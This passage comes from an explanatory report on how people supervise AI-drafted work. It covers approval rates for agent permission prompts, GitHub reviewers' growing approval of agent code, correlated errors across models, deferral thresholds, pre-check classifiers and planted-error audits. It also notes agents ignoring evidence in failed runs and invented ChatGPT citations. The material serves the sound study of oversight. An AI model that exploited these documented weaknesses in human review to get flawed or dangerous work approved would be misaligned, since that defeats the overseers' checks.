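| Who decided which actions to ask about | Requests per person | Requests that went too far | Share of those that people approved |
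|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action needed approval) | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| AI reviewer | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

People who received fewer requests did not examine them more critically, even when most of the requests should have been refused. The third group did worst. They chose to be asked in 81% of their rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. That approval rate partly reflects who received the requests, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw requests for it. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, the third group stopped only 40% of the excessive actions, compared to 60% in the first group.

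Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone's requests fell from 200 a day to 20. Some of the excessive actions were also harmless or even welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that supervisors will use the time saved by better flags to think harder about each one. A system that chooses which items to send to a person also needs some way to tell whether that person is checking them.

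### Approving more AI-written code over time

Approval can also become more common over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

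Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as carefully, whereas these reviewers commented less. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

But comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, because reviewers write many of them to ask for changes. The share of reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a drop of 20%. If reviewers commented only when they withheld approval, and just as much each time, comments would also have fallen by 20%. The observed 22% fall in comments is therefore about what we would expect if the code had improved and reviewers were reading it as carefully as before.

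The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues tried to rule out general improvement by separating the effects of a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, and found that experience mattered more. However, the two increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, in which case the code they received would have improved as they gained experience.

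In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient about everything. They may have come to trust agents more, or the agents' code may have improved. The median time before a reviewer responded to an agent's change also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog that would give reviewers another reason to approve quickly.

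Other evidence is also mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but engineers did not later reverse or fix more of them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which looks more like a change in how they supervise than a loss of interest.

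The Claude Code test is better evidence of habituation than the GitHub reviews, because every planted command was dangerous, so approving one was always a mistake. However, the test covers a single session of clicking through prompts, whereas a code reviewer has hours to decide and can read the whole change. To find out whether GitHub reviewers had become careless, researchers would need to compare the number of defects in the changes those reviewers approved early and late.

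## Reviewing work that a worker and an AI produced together

The worker often checks an AI draft before the supervisor does. How much the supervisor's review adds depends on whether they can spot errors the worker missed.

### Two checks on the same draft

Suppose a worker in the hypothetical office catches 60% of the errors in AI drafts and the supervisor catches half of the rest. Of 100 errors, 40 get past the worker, and 20 of those also get past the supervisor.

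This assumes that the errors the worker missed are no harder to see than the others. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 errors are easy to see and 50 are hard, and that the worker catches all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. A supervisor who read the raw drafts would catch 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, which is still half of the total. But only 40 errors are left after the worker's review, all of them hard, so the supervisor catches 8 and misses 32, even though both people read as carefully as before.

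Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models that works for any two checkers. If one checker misses a share *m*₁ of all errors, the other misses *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that escapes both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

For a worker who misses 40% and a supervisor who would miss 50% of the errors in raw drafts, it gives these results:

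| Correlation between misses | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.49 | 32% |
| 0.82 (the maximum) | 40% |

If the correlation between the errors the worker misses and those the supervisor misses is at its maximum, the supervisor catches nothing that the worker missed. The actual correlation is unknown, but it is probably well above zero, because both people read the same polished text and often rely on the same file.

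### What a second checker adds

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. In a flight simulation with an automated aid that sometimes failed, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about the bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but not to miss fewer events.

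The crew members watched the same displays at the same time, whereas a supervisor reads the work later and can consult other documents. Nurses who double-check medicines are a closer parallel. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, a 29% reduction. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

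Later evidence is no stronger. AHRQ PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* summarizes a review by Koyama and colleagues. Only one high-quality study in the review found fewer errors with double-checking, and none found less harm to patients.

One reason may be that the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. According to the digest site IVTeam, the nurses nearly always did the required double-check but rarely did it independently. In many "primed" checks, one nurse had already given the other an idea of the answer, and these checks prevented no more errors than a single check. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so double-checking 1,000 medicines would take 107 hours and, at the error rates in the classic study, prevent less than one error.

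Staff may also leave out most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, high workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip it. A supervisor with a larger team would face more interruptions and a higher workload.

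The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organization, still recommends double-checks for selected uses. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that the review mainly exposed a lack of good studies. That objection is fair, and the poor results for primed checks are weak evidence about independent ones. But a supervisor's check is usually primed, because the supervisor sees a finished letter with the worker's name on it before forming a view of what it should say.

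*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) shows how several people can each leave the checking to someone else. A federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers over invented citations in two court filings. Matthew Reeves had, without checking them, added citations from ChatGPT to drafts by his colleague William Cranford. Neither Cranford nor William Lunsford, who led their practice group, checked the additions. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction their firm.

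Lunsford thus answered for citations he had neither written nor added. The errors entered while one lawyer was reviewing another's draft, so a reviewer's changes may need checking too. By the standard of the calculation above, the errors were also easy to catch, because looking up each case would have exposed them.

### When a second check weakens the first

Workers may check less because they know that a supervisor will read the work. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker weighs the reward for success and the penalty for failure against the effort. A small difference in how well a worker checks can change which option they choose, so checking may stop suddenly rather than gradually. For this to happen in the model, errors need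 only hurt the worker less than the employer; the worker need not be lazy or trust the AI too much.

A supervisor can reduce that burden further. Suppose a worker in the hypothetical office finds errors as fast as the earlier catch-rate curve assumes, 5% of drafts are flawed, and an error that reaches a claimant takes up two hours of the worker's time. At first, each minute of checking saves the worker an average of 1.6 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile for about 1.6 minutes per draft, which catches 34% of the errors.

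If a supervisor catches half of the errors that the worker misses and sends those letters back, and each returned letter takes the worker 20 minutes, then a missed error takes an average of 70 minutes of the worker's time instead of 120. Even the first minute of checking now saves slightly less than a minute, so a worker who cares only about their own time stops checking.

| Arrangement | Errors that escape |
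|---|---|
| Worker checks, no supervisor | 66% |
| Worker checks as before, supervisor catches half of the rest | 33% |
| Worker stops checking, supervisor catches half | 50% |

The supervisor still reduces escaped errors, but by about half as much as expected. Pride or concern for the claimant would lead many workers to keep checking, and Huang and colleagues do not measure how many would stop. Even so, the example suggests that a supervisor's catch rate can overstate what the supervisor adds, because it leaves out any change in the workers' checking.

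### Polished drafts with hidden flaws

Careless writing used to be a rough sign of careless work. Suppose the hypothetical supervisor has ten workers, who submit 120 letters a day, six of them flawed. Suppose also that before the workers had AI, 60% of flawed letters and 10% of sound ones were badly written. About 15 letters a day would be badly written, including, on average, 3.6 of the six flawed ones. The supervisor could read all 15 properly in an hour and a half.

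If every worker uses AI to polish the prose, every letter will be well written. The chance that a well-written letter is flawed then rises from 2.3% to 5%, even though the workers make no more mistakes than before. A supervisor who still checks less carefully when the writing is good will now do so for all the letters.

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed fewer than half of the silent defects, which the compulsory test did not catch. They readily identified defects in other tasks, where the agent's code failed the test and a comment pointed to the problem. They could not hand in that code until it passed.

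Tests and workers are therefore likely to remove the obvious errors before a supervisor sees the work, leaving a larger share of hard ones, as in the two-check calculation. Feedback did not make workers' confidence a better indicator of whether they had fixed the hard errors. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions, but on the next three their confidence still averaged 4.22 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent defect and 3.94 when they had not.

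Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so a supervisor can't assume that five more minutes would have revealed it.

Programming experience also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident in their work. A supervisor might therefore spend more time reviewing novices' work, even when it looks as good as an expert's.

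Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, improving with practice or feedback. They were about as likely to do some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second they more often tested something that could expose the defect and understood the result. Some participants had asked the agent that wrote the code to check it. A worker's statement that they tested code therefore means little unless the supervisor knows what they tested.

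Seeing an agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence.

### When the supervisor does not know who wrote the draft

A supervisor may not know which items an AI drafted. Workers may not mention using AI because they expect closer review or less credit, and some may not think a little help is worth mentioning.

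How much it helps a supervisor to know which letters the AI drafted depends on how the error rates differ. Suppose half of the 120 letters are AI drafts and 8% of those are flawed, compared to 2% of the rest. The average is still 5%. A supervisor who can't tell them apart gives each letter 3 minutes and, on the basic catch-rate curve, catches 53% of the errors. A supervisor who can tell them apart could spend 5 minutes on each AI draft and 1 minute on each of the others, and would catch 61%. That is useful, but only about as good as having one or two fewer workers to oversee. If AI drafts had fewer errors than human ones, the supervisor should spend more time on the human ones instead.

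Disclosing AI use can also help the supervisor decide what to check. Invented citations are a familiar risk with AI drafts, so a supervisor who knew that an AI had supplied a brief's citations might look up every case. Without that information, the supervisor may assume that the worst citation error would be a wrong page number.

### Calling the AI an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check the same documents differently depending on who they think wrote them. Human-resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager.

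Among the 813 managers analyzed, the label made no significant difference to the main outcomes on average. The results differed among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on organization or workflow charts. In the researchers' initial survey, 23% of managers reported that their companies did this.

| | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Companies that list AI agents, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
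|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 41% | Less than 1 point | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review when a wrong request had a cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |

These figures come from a March 2026 draft. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version and gives the main result as a 16% fall in error detection. In the draft, the 16% fall is in a score that combines the catch rate with the share of flagged items that were errors. That score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The catch rate alone fell 19%, from 37% to about 30%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives that fall as 18%.

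Requests for another review rose by 44%. Wiles told HRD that managers were "kicking it down the road", but that is less clear because asking was often the right choice under the experiment's rules. Managers gained prize tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more, and the average manager caught well under half. In the companies that listed AI agents, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

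When requesting an extra review was free, about 97% of managers in the "AI tool" group asked for one. In an office, though, somebody has to do that review. If supervisors could pass work upward that freely, another layer of management would have to check nearly everything.

The subgroup results call for caution, partly because the sample was small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, each label had only about 60 of them. The researchers randomized the label but not whether a company listed AI agents on its organization chart, and companies that do tend to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did. However, they tested many outcomes, so one or two apparent effects could be due to chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the error detection result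 than for the increase in requests, which was much larger relative to its uncertainty.

*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), the study's public registration, lists the three labels and the main outcomes but not the subgroup. The full analysis plan is not public, so it is unclear whether the researchers chose the subgroup comparison in advance.

Across all managers, average scores were almost identical with the three authorship labels. HRD and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, both report that managers were most careful with drafts by a human, but that does not hold for the group as a whole. Knowing that an AI wrote a draft may therefore do little to improve checking. However, every document a manager received had the same label, so no manager could shift time from other drafts to the AI drafts. Nearly a quarter of the "AI tool" group also failed to identify the author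 correctly afterward, which would weaken any effect of the label.

### Workers who share an AI model

People who work separately tend to make different mistakes, but people who use the same AI model may all submit the same one. For example, a model might give an income limit that was replaced last month, and ten caseworkers might each put it in a letter.

Using different models reduces this risk less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer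 mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Newer measurements support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

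Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. With *n* models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent opinions. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

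Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide those people, so a few of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the models' errors were also strongly correlated on a different task with fixed correct answers.

A supervisor may use one AI model to check drafts written by another. Gorbett and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models to see which claims each model treated as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different method of reading the models' internal activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate checker may be more useful than choosing one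 from a different family.

All these studies gave every model the same questions. Workers handle different cases, word their requests differently and edit the results, so their errors should be less correlated than the models' errors. How much less depends on how often workers on the team need the same rule or calculation.

### Many failures at once

Shared mistakes may not change the average number of errors, but they concentrate the errors on the same days. Suppose each of the hypothetical supervisor's ten workers writes one letter a day about a particular benefit, and each letter has a 5% chance of being wrong. In one office, the workers make mistakes independently. In the other, all ten letters are right on 95% of days, and on the remaining 5% the AI gives everyone the same wrong answer.

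| | Flawed letters a day, on average | Days with no flawed letters | Days with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.5 | 60% | 0.006% |
| Shared mistakes | 0.5 | 95% | 5% |

The office with shared mistakes looks better on most days, and a manager who audited it for two weeks would probably find nothing wrong. About once a month, however, all ten claimants would get a wrong answer, and the supervisor may have ten letters to send back at once. With independent mistakes, five or more flawed letters would turn up on the same day about once in 16,000 working days.

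The repetition also gives the supervisor more chances to notice the mistake. If the supervisor has only a 20% chance of catching it in any one letter, and the ten chances are independent, the supervisor will catch it at least once on 89% of the days when it occurs. The supervisor can then check the other nine letters for it, as long as they have not gone out. A supervisor who treated each letter separately would catch the mistake in an average of two of the ten.

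The chances won't be independent if the supervisor is missing the same information as the AI. A supervisor who hasn't heard that the income limit changed will approve all ten letters, and seeing the same figure repeatedly may make it look more reliable. An unusual run of identical answers is a reason to check the source, even if each letter looks right.

Shared errors may also fall into recognizable types. On the items that every model in Kohli's study got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were that two sentences contradicted each other, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. An office could look for similar clusters by recording the type of each correction and which AI tool the worker had used.

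How an office divides its reviews also affects whether anyone notices the pattern. If the ten letters go to ten different supervisors, about two of them will catch the mistake on an average bad day. Unless those two discuss it, each will probably treat it as one worker's error and send back a single letter.

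## Ways to catch more errors with the same number of supervisors

A company that can't hire more supervisors can still change how many items each supervisor receives, how long an item takes to check, how alert supervisors stay, or which items they read.

| What changes | Remedies | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Automatic approval, automated pre-checks | Nobody sees the errors that the machine passes |
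| Time needed per item | Checklists, clearer records of what an agent did | Reviewers get faster and more confident but no more accurate |
| Attention | Planted errors, breaks, rotation | The remedy uses up review time |
| Choice of items | Sampling, risk-based selection | The risk score is wrong |

### Reading a sample properly

In the hypothetical office, 20 workers submit 240 items a day, of which 12 are flawed. Suppose again that the supervisor needs a minute with each item before finding anything. A supervisor who reads each item for *t* minutes has time for 360/*t* of them, and catches

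(360/*t*) × 0.05 × 0.9(1 − e^(−0.3(*t* − 1)))

errors a day. This is highest when *t* is about 3.3 minutes.

| Items read | Minutes each | Catch rate in the items read | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1.5 | 13% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 109 | 3.3 | 45% | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 6 | 70% | 2.1 | 9.9 |

Sampling catches about 60% more errors than skimming, but four out of five still escape.

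The best reading time doesn't depend on the error rate or the number of items. With nine workers or fewer, the supervisor has at least 3.3 minutes for every item and should check them all. Checking everything is also better at any team size if there is no start-up time, or if the worst errors are obvious at a glance. For example, a supervisor who reads only 109 of 240 letters would miss more than half of those addressed to the wrong person.

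The office can also use a random sample to estimate the error rate, as long as it allows for the errors the supervisor misses. The supervisor finds errors in about 2.2% of the sampled items, and dividing by the 45% catch rate gives the true figure of 5%. After 20 working days, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, if the office knew the catch rate exactly. A single day's sample gives little information, since the supervisor would find no errors on about one day in 12.

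Sampling can also expose a mistake that many letters share. If ten of the day's letters give the same outdated income limit, sampling gives the supervisor a 90% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 74% for skimming all the letters. These figures assume that the supervisor's chances of noticing the mistake in each letter are independent.

### Sending people the doubtful items

A supervisor can catch more errors than random sampling would if something predicts which items contain them. Suppose a risk score picks out 60 of the 240 items, and these contain 8 of the 12 errors. The supervisor could spend 5.5 minutes on each of the 60 and 3 minutes on each of ten chosen at random from the other 180. That would catch about 5.4 errors a day, more than twice as many as random sampling.

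A person sometimes helps most on items other than those most likely to be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines how to divide decisions between people and AI. In the study, members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

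In the first experiment, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. When it was 50%, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. The researchers therefore predicted that it would be best to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and have people decide the rest. They tested this in a second experiment with new participants.

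| Who decided | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last arrangement was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people every statement and the AI's probability, and it took less than half the human time. For an overloaded supervisor, the time saved may matter more than the added accuracy. However, the arrangement was only 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

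People add less as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web search. The model alone was right about 86.4% of statements. The best division of work would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Both predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. A supervisor who knows the cases may add more than an amateur fact-checker, especially when the question isn't a simple true or false.

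This approach depends on scores that match how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's raw scores by grouping similar ones and calculating the share of true statements in each group. When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability in words instead of extracting it from the model's output probabilities, accuracy was 67.5%, barely better than the 66% from calling every statement true.

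An office can make the same correction with its own records. Suppose a drafting tool rates 1,000 letters as 99% likely to be right, and a thorough check of a random 200 finds 12 flawed. The error rate among such letters is about 6% instead of 1%, so supervisors may need to review them.

The office should keep sampling the items it considers safe, because the score may become less reliable when the tool or the cases change. The ten "safe" letters a day in the earlier example add up to 200 in 20 working days. About four would be flawed, and the supervisor would find about two. That sample is large enough to show a jump in the error rate to 10%, but not a rise from 2% to 3%.

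### Changing the threshold when the queue grows

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied how a system should refer questions to experts who have limited time. In their model, an AI answer has a probability *h* of being right and a wrong answer costs *K*. The system should refer the question if

*K*(1 − *h*) > *M*,

where *M* is the full cost of a referral, including the delay it causes to later questions.

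Suppose a missed error causes 120 minutes of extra work and a review takes 6 minutes. With no queue, the office should refer any item with more than a 5% chance of error. If the queue is so long that one more referral also causes delays equivalent to 18 minutes of work, *M* rises from 6 to 24 minutes and the threshold rises to 20%. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this rule for a busy reviewer, and here it is applied to the software that sends items to the queue.

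The system also has to learn how reliable the AI is, but it gets feedback on an answer only after it has referred the question and an expert has dealt with it. If the AI's first few answers to some type of question happen to be right, a system that treats them as representative may overestimate the AI's reliability, stop referring that type, and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate.

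The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose assumes the AI is less reliable than its record until there is enough evidence. In a run of 50,000 rounds, by their formula, if the AI had answered 20 out of 20 questions of one type correctly, the algorithm would treat it as only 52% reliable on that type. After 200 out of 200, the estimate would be 94%. In simulations with mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced avoidable losses when the experts had a backlog.

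Hurried supervisors can make mistakes, but the model treats experts as always right, so each referral is worth less on a busy day than the formula implies. Raising the threshold on those days also lets more errors through. An office that does this could record which items it released because of the backlog and sample them more heavily later.

### When a machine checks first

An automated pre-check can correct errors before the supervisor sees an item, or send the item back to the worker. Some of the evidence it needs may already be recorded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, so an early check could also have kept much of the later work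 from being wasted.

The paper concludes that independent judges could have caught most of these errors by reading the evidence the agents had ignored, but it did not test such judges. It also examined only failed runs, so it can't show how often judges would raise false alarms about successful ones. An AI model did the annotation.

A pre-check can also make people less likely to catch the errors it misses. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people made 35,613 judgments on safety-related tasks. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that they caught 36.7% of the errors alone and 20.6% with assistance. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with one assistant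 and 64.5% with another, because assisted people did better when the AI was right.

A pre-check must remove enough errors to make up for this. The hypothetical supervisor of ten workers catches 53% of errors on the basic curve. If a pre-check removed half of the errors and the supervisor still caught 53% of the rest, the total would be 77%. If the supervisor's catch rate fell to 30%, the same proportional drop as in the study by Shi and colleagues, the total would be 65%. At that lower rate, a pre-check that removed less than roughly a third of the errors would let more errors through than no pre-check.

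The calculation may underestimate the benefit of a good pre-check, such as Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands. It may also overestimate the benefit, because the errors that get past a machine are likely to be harder to see and rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets become rarer.

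One way to protect the supervisor's attention is to use the machine's score to choose which items they review, but not show them the score. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who decided the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's probability did almost as well as those who saw it, and took less time. This may not work where the machine can identify a specific problem, such as a citation that doesn't exist, because the supervisor would have to search for a problem the machine had already found.

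Companies can also cancel the benefit by accepting more work. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, better screening halves an agency's error rate, but AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Checklists and clearer records

Supervisors may spend much of their time on each item working out what the worker or agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten this step for people checking a web-browsing AI agent. The agent's usual record lists every action, with summaries and screenshots.

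In a first study, 12 people used this record while running several tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

The researchers then designed a display that works partly like a checklist, listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy, but the time saved could help on its own if a supervisor used it to check more items.

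That gain could disappear if confidence leads supervisors to stop checking sooner. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A useful record would therefore show the evidence for each requirement, such as the price on the aquarium's own website, as well as the steps the agent took.

A checklist also works only if people follow it, and participants in the hospital simulation of medicine checks typically skipped most of the steps. Requiring a procedure can have other drawbacks. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of a large retailer who all had the same AI tool. Requiring pairs of employees to use the tool together in a structured procedure was associated with lower document quality than letting them use it as they liked. The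 procedure was for producing documents, so the result is only a caution against assuming that more structure helps reviewers.

Giving supervisors a short list of past errors, with the source to check for each, seems more promising than telling them to verify everything, because with a list they always know what is left to check.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can make reviewers more alert and measure how many they catch. Airports do both with threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the system records the hit rate. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum rate, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

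Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% for projected threats at one European airport. That may be higher than the rate for real threats. Fifty-one screeners judged that 34% of the images looked wrong or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. Screeners might learn to look for these oddities instead of weapons.

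Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets can also improve detection of real ones. In one, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In an earlier experiment, the benefit depended on which letter the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. So planting spelling mistakes would probably not help a supervisor notice that a letter cites a repealed law.

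It is less clear that planted errors make people better at telling sound work from flawed work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of using the same amount of reviewer time on simulated scans. In one, two people read every scan. In the other, one person read each scan, and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting raised both detections and false alarms, and readers told scans with a target from scans without one about as well as under double reading. The groups were small, but the comparison suits an office with a fixed number of supervisors. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but false alarms were so rare in their study that a change would have been hard to detect.

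Planted errors also take time to read. In the letter-search experiment, they made up a quarter of all displays, but participants had no overall time limit. If a quarter of the items read by the hypothetical supervisor of ten workers were planted, the time per item would fall from 3 minutes to 2.25 and the catch rate from 53% to 44%. If the supervisor's attention then improved as much as the students' did, the catch rate would recover only to 49%. Planting three letters a day would lower the catch rate by less than one percentage point. For a busy supervisor, planted errors are therefore more useful as a measurement than as a way to stay alert.

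### Breaks and rotation

Short breaks take little time away from checking. If the supervisor of ten workers takes ten minutes off, the time per item falls from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 55 seconds, and the catch rate on the basic curve falls by about 2% of its value. To make up for this, the break must improve detection in the remaining time by about 1.8%. Two such breaks would have to improve it by just under 4%.

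Giving supervisors breaks could help them catch more errors, since food inspectors in Ibanez and Toffel's study cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. But the study did not test whether breaks reverse that decline. Breaks clearly helped in experiments where people watched clock faces and other monotonous displays, but attention may fade more slowly when people review case files.

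Rotation gives reviewers a change of task without reducing the total time they spend on review. Two supervisors might alternate between an hour of checking and an hour of coaching. Reviewers who switch partway through a case could have to go over its details again when they return, so it makes sense to switch between cases.

Software could also send supervisors fewer items as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates experts whose accuracy rises to a peak and then declines as their workload builds up. In the simulation, items that the AI handles add no fatigue. The decline is an assumption, so an office would have to measure how its own supervisors' accuracy changes with workload before using such a system. It would also need to know that the AI was more reliable than a tired supervisor on the items sent to the AI instead.

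### Whether reviewers make good work worse

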